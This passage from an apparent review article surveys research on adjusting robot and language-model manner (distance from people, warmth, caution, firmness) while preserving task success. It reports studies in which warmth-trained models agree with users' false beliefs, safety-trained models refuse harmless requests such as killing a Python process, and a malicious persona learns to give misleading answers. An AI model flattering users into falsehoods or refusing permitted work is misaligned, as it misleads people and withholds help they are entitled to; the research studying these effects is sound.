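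Zhou and colleagues trained four models on the same 11,100 demonstrations. They also wrote two expert programs, which had access to the exact positions of the objects. One, the full-state expert, also had access to the person's position, the person's current activity and the step the robot should take next.

| Policy | Success | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance | Time within 10 cm |
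|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |
| Full-state expert | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |

Of the four trained models, π0 succeeded most often, but it hit the person twice as often as ACT, an older and simpler imitation method. Collisions already count as failures, yet a buyer who compared only success rates would still choose π0. SmolVLA had both the lowest success rate and the most collisions, so the results don't show a general trade-off between skill and safety.

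The full-state expert shows that a robot can do these tasks almost perfectly without touching anyone. By the earlier definition, a policy with both high success and few collisions exists, but ordinary training failed to find it. However, the expert had information that the trained models had to work out from camera images, so its success doesn't prove that a robot relying on cameras could do as well.

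ACT's better safety figures may not reflect caution, because a robot that fumbles with an object far from the person also avoids collisions. HARP-Bench doesn't measure whether a robot waited or changed its route at the right moment. Many of its tasks also test more than how the robot does the work. When a person puts one of the items away, for example, that changes the task itself by leaving the robot less to do. Distance is most clearly a preference about how the work is done in the ten tasks where the person does something unrelated nearby. π0 succeeded in 31% of those runs and ACT in 18%, but Zhou and colleagues report safety figures only for all 37 tasks combined.

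Another experiment suggests that training a robot around people need not make it worse at tasks when nobody is present. Zhou and colleagues trained separate ACT models for 25 tasks, using demonstrations either with or without people. Including people raised average success around people from 10% to 15% and left success on the same tasks with nobody present almost unchanged, at 41% instead of 42%. Success with nobody present was low under both kinds of training, so the models had little skill to lose.

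### Adjustable weights for navigation

HARP-Bench compares different robots, but the hospital wants to change how far one robot stays from people. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, did this with a wheeled robot whose policy takes four weights as inputs. The weights set the importance of a short path, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. They vary during training, and the policy learns to maximise a weighted sum like the one for the delivery robot.

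Changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour without retraining. A language model converts requests such as "please keep clear of my path" into weights, so users don't have to choose numbers. Their preferences are not supposed to override the separate requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions.

Sethuraman and colleagues ran the robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, five times without a preference and five times with a request for maximum distance from people. The last column below is a rough estimate, the average path length divided by the average speed.

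| Place | Distance from person | Speed | Path length | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 → 1.25 m | 0.23 → 0.17 m/s | 2.82 → 2.66 m | 12 → 16 s |
| Kitchen | 1.42 → 2.01 m | 0.24 → 0.09 m/s | 3.26 → 3.88 m | 14 → 43 s |
| Supermarket | 0.94 → 1.23 m | 0.20 → 0.12 m/s | 2.31 → 3.28 m | 12 → 27 s |

The robot kept a greater distance in all three places, as requested, but it also slowed down in all three. In the kitchen, the trip took about three times as long. A hospital robot with a ten-minute deadline could fail to deliver on time because of an otherwise harmless preference. The results show that the weights change how the robot moves, but Sethuraman and colleagues don't report how often it still reached its goal on these trips.

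Other requests had side effects too. When the researchers asked for the shortest path in the kitchen, the robot took it at 0.09 m/s and arrived much later than it did without a preference. But when they asked for a lower speed in the office, the speed fell from 0.23 to 0.09 m/s, while the distance from people and the path length hardly changed.

The side effects could come from the navigation policy, which may have learned to slow the robot whenever it keeps its distance. They could also come from the language model, which sets all four weights at once and may have lowered the speed because it detected a person. Changing one weight by hand while holding the other three fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

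The effect of a request also depends on the room. In the supermarket, a request to stay away from glass bottles increased the average distance from them by only 0.12 m, from 0.94 to 1.06 m. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the small increase to the store's layout, which left the robot little free space.

The system is also slow to respond to a new request, taking about 19 seconds in total to describe the scene, update the stored rules and choose the weights. The robot keeps navigating with the old weights in the meantime, but a visitor who asks it to keep clear may have walked past before the new ones take effect.

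### When caution stops the robot

A robot that keeps too far from people may stop moving. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning program classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. Suppose the hospital robot can predict a visitor's position to within half a metre one second ahead, but only to within a metre and a half three seconds ahead. In a corridor three metres wide, the visitor could then be anywhere from wall to wall. If the planner excludes every place where a person might be, the robot has no path left.

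*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarises arguments that even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem. If three visitors are walking side by side down a corridor towards the robot and the planner assumes they will continue straight ahead, it will find no way past, however accurately it predicts their paths. But people usually make room for someone coming the other way. The planner has to account for this cooperation, because the visitors' paths depend partly on what the robot does.

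*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* compares planners with and without a model of cooperation. The cooperative planner performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A leading planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

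The planner that assumed nobody would step aside was less safe, although that assumption may seem more cautious. A robot that stops in the middle of a crowd or swerves unnecessarily can get in people's way.

Another remedy is to keep the robot out of places where it is likely to get stuck. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where pedestrians will walk, mark the zone where the robot could freeze or obstruct them, and steer the robot around it. They report over 80% less freezing and up to 50% higher success than with earlier methods in difficult scenarios. The robot also scored better on their measure of consideration for pedestrians.

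In both cases, better planning improved success and manner together. The earlier planners did not use all the room the crowd left, so the robot could become more considerate without succeeding less often. If a developer only increases the distance that one of the earlier planners must keep from people, the robot will probably freeze more often. Counting the robot's stops and measuring how long they last would reveal this.

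### Separate rewards for separate preferences

Some methods adjust only one preference at a time. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to wipe a table with any pressure between gentle and firm by arranging the demonstrations along a single learned scale. A language model then chose a point on the scale to match the user's request. The method required labels only for the two extremes. The researchers leave requests that combine preferences, such as "wipe firmly but slowly", to future work. They measured only how closely the arm matched the requested style and did not separately score whether the table was clean.

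In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give each preference its own reward. People watch videos of two attempts at a task and compare them on qualities they can name themselves, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. They don't have to choose an overall winner, which is hard when, for example, one robot drops the toast and the other picks it up with its gripper instead of the spatula.

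A reward model learns to give each attempt a score r for each named quality. It assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one attempt to the other:

probability of preferring attempt A on quality q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, q) − r(B, q)))

If attempt A scores one point higher than attempt B for speed, the model predicts that people will call A the faster one about 73% of the time. The robot's policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into the instruction. To get a fast and smooth attempt, the user asks for high scores on both. Because the scores stay separate, nobody has to decide during training how to weigh speed against smoothness.

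On four tasks with a real robot arm, average success was 75%, compared with 31% to 37% for the other methods. One of those methods trained its policy the same way but asked people only which attempt was better overall. It reached 34%, even though people made as many comparisons for it in three of the four tasks. Separate judgments therefore seem to improve success as well as manner. This is partly because many of the named qualities, such as how well the robot placed a plate, describe success. In one task, the quality was which bowl the cube ended up in, which was also the task's goal.

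A simulated task gives better evidence about how a task is done. The robot had to put a square nut on one of two pegs. The initial demonstrations included fast and slow attempts for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. When Torne and colleagues asked for high scores on both "speed" and "right peg", the robot succeeded every time and took an average of 253 steps, while the policies trained on overall preferences took over 390. The robot had combined the fast movement shown only for the left peg with the movement to the right one. LIBERO-PeRM's models rarely managed this kind of combination.

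The network was small, the simulation was simple, and the two qualities hardly interfere with each other. Speed and care may be harder to combine, since high scores on both could require something the arm can't do. Torne and colleagues have yet to automate the choice of target scores, so the user still has to make it.

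## Changing warmth, caution and personality

Warmth seems easy to separate from task success. For almost any question, someone could write an answer that is both kind and correct, such as "That sounds frightening, and no, you shouldn't take those two tablets together." Kindness and correctness conflict only when the correct answer is something the user doesn't want to hear. A model could therefore become warmer without becoming less accurate, but training may not produce that result.

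### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The set included refusals so that the models would not learn to comply with everything. They then trained each model on the warm replies for two passes.

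The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (part of the MASK test). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Afterwards, they were higher by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points.

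The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship with the model, the stakes or a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

| What the user added | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
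| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the belief, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with it.

Researchers call this sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a useful test for it: the user must reveal a belief or wish, the reply must shift towards it, and the shift must make the reply less truthful or less critical. Sympathy alone doesn't meet this test, so the warm model's fault was agreeing about the Earth, which it could have avoided while still being sympathetic.

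The abstract of the warmth study reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is much larger than the averages above. None of those averages exceeds 12.1 points, and the rise on unaltered questions was below 10 on all four tests. The abstract's range only makes sense as a description of particular models in the worse conditions, since single models can do much worse than the average. A better summary of warmth training's typical effect is a rise of 7 points on unaltered questions and 11 or 12 on the difficult ones.

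### What the checks rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other explanations. On standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would have found nearly all of the warm models acceptable.

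Length explains very little of the rise in errors. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the error rate still rose by 6.99 points.

Their most important check was a control in which they trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', and were always lower than the warm versions'. The comparison is fairest for the two open models, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, which had identical settings for both kinds of training. Cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers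 used a lower learning rate for it, which made each example change the model less.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised errors, but by less and not for every model and task. When the user stated a false belief, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

### A reply that blames the conversations

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the declines in the warmth study came from distribution shift, a mismatch between training and test data, rather than from warmth. ShareGPT's long, rambling conversations are very different from test questions, and training on unfamiliar material can make a model forget skills, whatever the material's tone. To test this explanation, they trained models on ShareGPT conversations with the replies unchanged.

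They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about eight billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. One copy of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, on the tests that both studies used:

| Test | Llama: original / warm replies | Qwen3: original / warm replies | DeepSeek: original / warm replies |
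|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The warm copy's score fell more than the other copy's in four of the twelve comparisons, less in seven and by the same amount in one. Over the first three tests, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. In this experiment, the conversations lowered scores, and warmth did not lower them further on average.

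Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. GPT-4o wrote one set of uniformly warm answers and another whose tone suited the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on these examples removed most of the damage, and no model trained on the uniformly warm answers lost more than four points on school mathematics, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

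Some of that may come from practice on similar questions, because the training set included hundreds of mathematics and medical questions from the same sources as the tests. But it included none from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and scores on those two tests fell by at most three points. This is good evidence that a model can learn a warm tone without losing much factual knowledge.

### Two controls that answer different questions

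The cold control and the unchanged-tone control seem to contradict each other, since one found training on these conversations harmless and the other found it harmful. They can both be right. Suppose that training on the conversations adds D points of errors whatever the tone, that warm rewriting adds W, and that cold rewriting adds C. If the effects simply add up, the warmth study measured two sums:

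warm training: D + W ≈ 7

cold training: D + C ≈ 0 or less

Subtracting one from the other shows that warm training is at least 7 points worse than cold training, but not how W compares with zero. The conversations may be harmless, and warmth may cause all the harm. Or the conversations may make the model 7 points worse, while warmth has no effect and coldness happens to reverse the loss. Llama-70b became somewhat more accurate after cold training, so coldness may well have an effect of its own, which makes the second explanation more plausible than it sounds.

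Training with an unchanged tone gives the direct measurement of D that the warmth study lacked. But Shi and colleagues trained under harsher conditions, with about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, although their models saw each conversation once instead of twice. After their unchanged-tone training, Llama lost 14 points in school mathematics and DeepSeek lost 27. The warm models in the warmth study kept their mathematics performance, so D was probably much smaller there. The reply shows that training on ShareGPT conversations can do this much damage, but it doesn't show that this happened in the warmth study.

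The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA and required a matching answer on TriviaQA, which can penalise a correct answer for its phrasing. They also tested sycophancy with opinion questions, on which the original Llama already agreed with the user 96.3% of the time, leaving little room for an increase.

Their own results contain the best evidence that warmth does do harm. MASK asks a model for things like a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landing was a hoax, and scores whether it stays honest under the pressure. These are the scores after training on the data that resembled the tests:

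| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Tone fitted to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Both trained versions learned from the same prompts, so distribution shift can't easily explain the difference between them. Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models and left each less honest than the fitted tone did. The test has only 125 prompts, and Qwen3's score rose by over 30 points after training on ShareGPT with either tone, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little. But their direction fits the original study, where warmth did most harm when telling the truth meant disagreeing with someone.

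The reply is right about lost knowledge, but it too quickly rules out warmth as a cause of the other problems. A better test would repeat the original study, with its models, settings and free-text tests, and train four versions of each model: one on the original responses, one on warm rewrites, one on cold rewrites, and one on responses that GPT-4o reworded without changing their tone. The fourth version is needed because any rewrite also replaces an older ChatGPT's wording with another model's. If the warm version does no worse than the reworded one, even when a sad user states a false belief, warmth isn't the cause. If it does worse only when the user is wrong, warmth makes the model less likely to correct people but doesn't reduce its knowledge. The available evidence favours this second outcome. The study should also train the same four versions on data that resembles the tests, because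 Shi and colleagues did so without a version whose tone was unchanged.

### Warmth from prompts and rewards

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so its effects can't come from forgetting. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the original study, and it scored 62.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 73.2% when prompted for plain, concise answers. On Llama, the same instructions lowered the MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6% but raised the score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt led the model to set out its reasoning. Warmth instructions can evidently reduce accuracy without any training, though it is hard to predict which tasks will suffer from one model to the next.

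Another prompt instructed the model to prioritize accuracy over warmth and never to let warmth lead it to agree with a wrong claim. With this prompt, Llama's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.50 to 0.85 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.12 to 0.66. Both models also scored slightly higher for empathy than with the plain prompt. Stating the order of priority worked better here than asking for warmth without mentioning accuracy.

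Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning with a reward mainly for empathy. Its empathy rating on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Mathematics and medical knowledge held up, but TriviaQA fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and honesty from 0.26 to 0.20. The fall in honesty is weak evidence because it amounts to about eight answers out of 125 and comes from a single run with no control condition, but it is in the same direction as the results of the experiments with warm examples.

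Their results for emotional users match the original study less closely. They put sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 questions and tested Llama and DeepSeek, each in its original, uniformly warm and fitted-tone versions. Honesty on MASK rose in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes pointed an upset user to a crisis line without answering the medical question. The warm Llama's dropped only from 0.53 to 0.49. Emotion can therefore disrupt a model's answers even without warmth training. But the warm versions were trained on data that resembled the test questions, so these results don't show whether sadness would have widened the gap for models trained on ShareGPT.

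### Training a whole personality

Companies that sell assistants usually train them to have a character, with traits such as curiosity or candour, but seldom publish how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a full method in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three small models with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

One way to train a character into a model starts with about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous character's claim to find levity in serious topics. A larger model reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts as itself. Training then makes the in-character answer in each pair more likely and the ordinary one less likely. Finally, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains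 on those. When told to drop any role-play, models trained this way stayed in character more reliably, on average, than models given a character through a system prompt or steering.

They ran five standard tests on three of the personas and reported little or no loss of capability except in the malicious one. The malicious version of Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. It had probably learned to give wrong answers, because the statements for this persona call for plausible advice that misleads. Qwen's malicious version lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU, which supports this reading because it shows that the model still had nearly all its knowledge.

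The good personas hurt performance a little more than the paper suggests. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing, drops of about six times the reported standard error. But Gemma's scores there rose slightly with both personas, and Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by over ten points, so training a character doesn't affect scores consistently.

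These results don't contradict the warmth study, where standard tests also mostly missed the damage. Maiya and colleagues scored the model on which of several printed answers it assigned the highest probability, so it never had to tell an unhappy user that they were wrong. The loving persona, which validates feelings and offers hopeful support, is the obvious one to test in that situation.

### Warmth and the ability to refuse

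The warm models in the original study still refused harmful requests. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote ShareGPT replies by the same method and trained four smaller models on them. This warmth training made two of the four more likely to comply with harmful requests. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate twenty times as high as the original study's, which may be why the results differed.

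They suspected that the users in the training data were too pleasant. If every warm reply goes to a friendly person with a reasonable request, the data contains no examples of replies that are both warm and firm. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and hard to please, and the replies to be warm and calming. On both safety tests, all four models trained on these pairs complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals, and they also sounded warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but left two models colder than the originals.

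Including difficult users separates being warm from giving in, much as matched demonstrations taught robot arms to respond to a stated preference rather than to the kitchen. However, the method lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

One of the safety tests also used a crude scoring rule, which counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A warm model often says "I'm sorry", even to people it is about to help, so the rule may make it look safer than it is. In the paper's own example of a warm refusal, the model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means by torture, and offers to help once the user explains. Cheung and Yang did not test whether their models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

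### Caution that spreads to harmless requests

The usual side effect of training a model to be more cautious is that it refuses harmless requests. A well-known example of such a request is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that stronger safety training can make a model reject such questions because they look like dangerous ones.

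*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. The training teaches a model to associate refusal with certain cues in harmful requests, some of which are innocent in themselves. Models refused harmless questions more often when their meaning was closer to the learned cues. Adding harmless training examples that contained the same cues, paired with helpful answers, substantially reduced excessive refusal while the models stayed resistant to attempts to trick them. General harmless conversations match the cues less closely. A developer who wants the hospital's assistant to refuse requests for poisons should also train it on ordinary questions about overdoses.

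*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes other remedies. Some sharpen the boundary between harmful and harmless requests during training, and others adjust the model's activations afterwards. The paper also points out that over-refusal arises even when every training example is labelled correctly, so more careful labelling won't remove it.

Since a model could avoid all harmful compliance by refusing everything, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures harmful compliance and excessive refusal together.

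### The safety tax on reasoning

Caution can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with danger. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had become less safe after being trained to reason at length. Later safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores on three tests. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, another set of safety examples, but it also reduced accuracy more.

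The paper calls the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only when reasoning is trained first and safety second. The order matters because the robot arm that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences second lost much of its ordinary skill, and learning both together prevented most of the loss. Later work has tried to reduce the trade-off while keeping the order. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning, or using safety examples with shorter reasoning, which one group found gave a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on examples of medium difficulty with rewards that a program can check.

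*SAVeR²* also defines the tax exactly:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the difference is zero or negative, there is no tax. This definition attributes the whole loss to safety, just as the warmth study attributed the whole loss to warmth, but some of the loss might come from further training on any unfamiliar text. Isolating the loss caused by safety itself would require a control model trained for as long on harmless examples of the same length and format.

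### Firmness that turns cold

The opposite adjustment is to make a model flatter less. Developers have good reason to want this, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes when a model is made less sycophantic.

The study tested eight recent models in 500 simulated conversations. Another model plays a user who shares a problem, wants a particular answer and keeps pressing for it over five messages. A judge gives each conversation two scores. The first covers sycophancy, such as dropping a sound position under pressure or giving undeserved praise. The second covers how the assistant treats the user: whether it acknowledges what they have shared, describes it accurately and leaves decisions to them. An assistant can tell the truth about a failed project and still score poorly on the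 second by ignoring that the user was humiliated.

With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of the eight were almost never cold. The exception was Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic of the eight, which failed the second test in 26.4% of the relevant conversations. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first, and a balanced one that kept the rules about standing firm but also asked for warmth in proportion:

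| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Coldness failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | under 1% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models and increased coldness in all eight, though for three of them the increase in coldness could be chance. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have shown an improvement and missed the coldness. Part of the coldness was requested, because the prompt also called for a neutral tone. But a three-sentence prompt about accuracy made three of four models colder, and one that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

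The balanced prompt avoided much of the coldness but lost some of the gain in firmness. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even with this prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in a quarter of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, which is too often for the hospital's assistant.

### Firmness that ignores evidence

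A firm model also has to correct itself when it is wrong. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured firmness and self-correction separately in four small open models. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and revise it in the second.

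Before any special training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer under pressure about 71% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions, and used evidence to correct a wrong one about 61% of the time. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of responses that favoured keeping a correct answer, and Llama learned to stick to its answer whether it was right or wrong. On a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when the evidence came in a reference note and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as their own view.

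The training made three of the models give in less on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those twelve cases it also made the model worse at using evidence. On questions about little-known people and things, however, Llama gave in less and used evidence better.

On the fact-checking questions, training on both skills together made Llama give in 26.4 points less often than before and use evidence slightly more often. But across all four models, a trade-off remained in seven of sixteen cases. Three of the seven involved Qwen3, which had little to gain because it had rarely given in before.

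Ma and colleagues found signs that giving in to pressure and using evidence are entangled inside the models. On one set of questions, they identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour, and between 32 and 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. Some overlap is unsurprising, since both behaviours end with the model replacing its answer. The overlap explains why training against one behaviour so easily weakens the other.

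The large models in *FIGS* did not have this problem. Some of its conversations test whether an assistant changes its position when the user produces good evidence, and no model failed to do so with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. Those models are far more capable, and prompting does not change a model's weights, so either difference could explain the result. Running the two-message test on a large model trained against sycophancy would help show which difference matters.

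## Why training on style can cause errors, and which training choices limit it

Training a model on style can cause it to make more mistakes even when every training example is correct. In the dispute over warm models, one side attributed the errors to warmth and the other to unfamiliar conversations. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple model, copying a teacher's usual phrasing is enough to cause wrong answers.

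### How a preferred phrasing can change the answer

Suppose the hospital's assistant has to say whether a patient can take two medicines together. It can say yes or no, and it has several phrasings for each. The model gives every phrasing a score and uses the one with the highest score. Liang and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score of a phrasing = semantic part + style part

The semantic part is the average score of all the phrasings with the same meaning. The style part is how far one phrasing lies above or below that average. Since the model uses only the top phrasing, its answer depends on the best phrasing on each side:

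lead of the right answer = (semantic part of the right answer − semantic part of the wrong answer) + (largest style part for the right answer − largest style part for the wrong answer)

The model answers correctly when the best phrasing of the right answer scores higher than the best phrasing of the wrong one. Suppose the right answer is "no", and it leads "yes" by 0.4 on meaning. Style training then adds 0.2 to the best phrasing of "no" and 0.9 to the best phrasing of "yes". The lead becomes 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the model says "yes". Phrasings of "no" still score higher on average, but one popular phrasing of "yes" scores higher than any of them.

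It may seem odd that "yes" gains anything here, because the teacher says yes only when yes is right. The gain comes from what the prompts have in common. Imitation links a phrasing to the features that the task's prompts share, with a strength proportional to

teacher's share for this phrasing − 1/M

where M is the number of phrasings for that answer. If there are two ways of saying yes and the teacher uses one of them 99% of the time, the strength is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. If the teacher uses both equally, it is zero. When every question mentions medicines, the teacher's favourite "yes" becomes linked to medicines in general, and its score also rises on questions where the answer is no.

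### Conditions and limits of the proof

The theorem compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a new task. Both start from the same model, which gets an earlier task entirely right and has no favourite phrasings. The theorem assumes that the new task's prompts have something in common and that the teacher's favourite phrasing is more dominant for one answer than for the other. Under these conditions, a short period of supervised fine-tuning causes errors on both tasks, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers causes none. In simulations with plentiful data, the difference between the methods disappeared when the teacher had no favourite phrasings or the prompts had nothing in common, which supports the explanation.

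The condition about a dominant phrasing may be relevant to warmth. If warm replies nearly always express agreement in the same few words but express disagreement in many different ways, this mechanism would push a model towards agreeing. Liang and colleagues did not study warm replies, so this is only a guess.

The proof covers a linear classifier with two possible meanings, one-token answers and a fixed representation of each prompt. None of these simplifications applies to a large language model. The proof also assumes unlimited data, and it guarantees only that the error rate is above zero.

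In a numerical example, the guarantee covered only the first three of a million training steps. Errors kept rising until about step 800, when they peaked at about 13% on the old task and 19% on the new one. By the end, they had fallen to 1.3% and 1.8%. The favourite phrasing kept its advantage, but the lead on meaning grew large enough to outweigh it. The example doesn't show where on this curve a real training run would stop.

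### Why rewarding only correctness avoids the damage

In this model, reinforcement learning avoids errors caused by style because it teaches no style preference. If two phrasings of the right answer start with equal scores and earn equal rewards, training changes both scores by the same amount, so they stay equal. The style part of each score therefore remains zero and can't outweigh the higher score the right answer gets for its meaning.

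This guarantee doesn't much help someone who wants to change the model's style. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, or 1.2 if its phrasing is short. The guarantee no longer holds, because the two phrasings earn different rewards. By the same algebra, training then links the short phrasing to the features the prompts share, as imitation does. The two effects should largely cancel if the bonus works equally for both answers, but they don't if short phrasings are available mostly for "yes".

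Liang and colleagues reversed the reward for individual phrasings at random, 5% to 20% of the time. This caused little forgetting when they averaged each update over many prompts, and more when training data was scarce. It was the closest they came to testing a reward for manner, but unlike a bonus for brevity, random reversals don't favour particular phrasings in the long run.

The proof also assumes that each training step accounts for every possible phrasing, whereas practical reinforcement learning samples only a few answers. A phrasing that happens to be sampled and rewarded becomes more likely relative to equally good phrasings that weren't. In simulations, sampling more answers for each prompt brought the results closer to the ideal case.

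So a developer who rewards how a task is done can't rely on this theorem to protect correctness, and needs another safeguard, such as the floor on success described earlier.

### When training for correctness weakens a style

Conversely, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *PerMix-RLVR* that rewarding only correctness can make a model slightly worse at staying in character when a system prompt assigns it a persona.

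In Liang and colleagues' model, all phrasings of the right answer are equally correct. When a model has to reason its way to an answer, some styles lead to the right answer more often than others, so a reward for correctness favours them. Oh and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified formula:

new share of a style ∝ old share × (1 + k × accuracy in that style)

The constant k is larger when the developer allows the model to move further from its original behaviour. Suppose a model talks like a textbook half the time and like a small child half the time, and is right 90% of the time in the textbook style and 50% of the time in the childlike style. With k = 10, the two factors are 10 and 6, so training reduces the childlike style from 50% of answers to 37.5%, even though the reward does not measure style.

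To test this, they trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. They then measured the models' accuracy on harder mathematics problems (MATH500) under 16 personas, and used the PersonaGym test to measure how consistently the models kept to an assigned persona in role-play.
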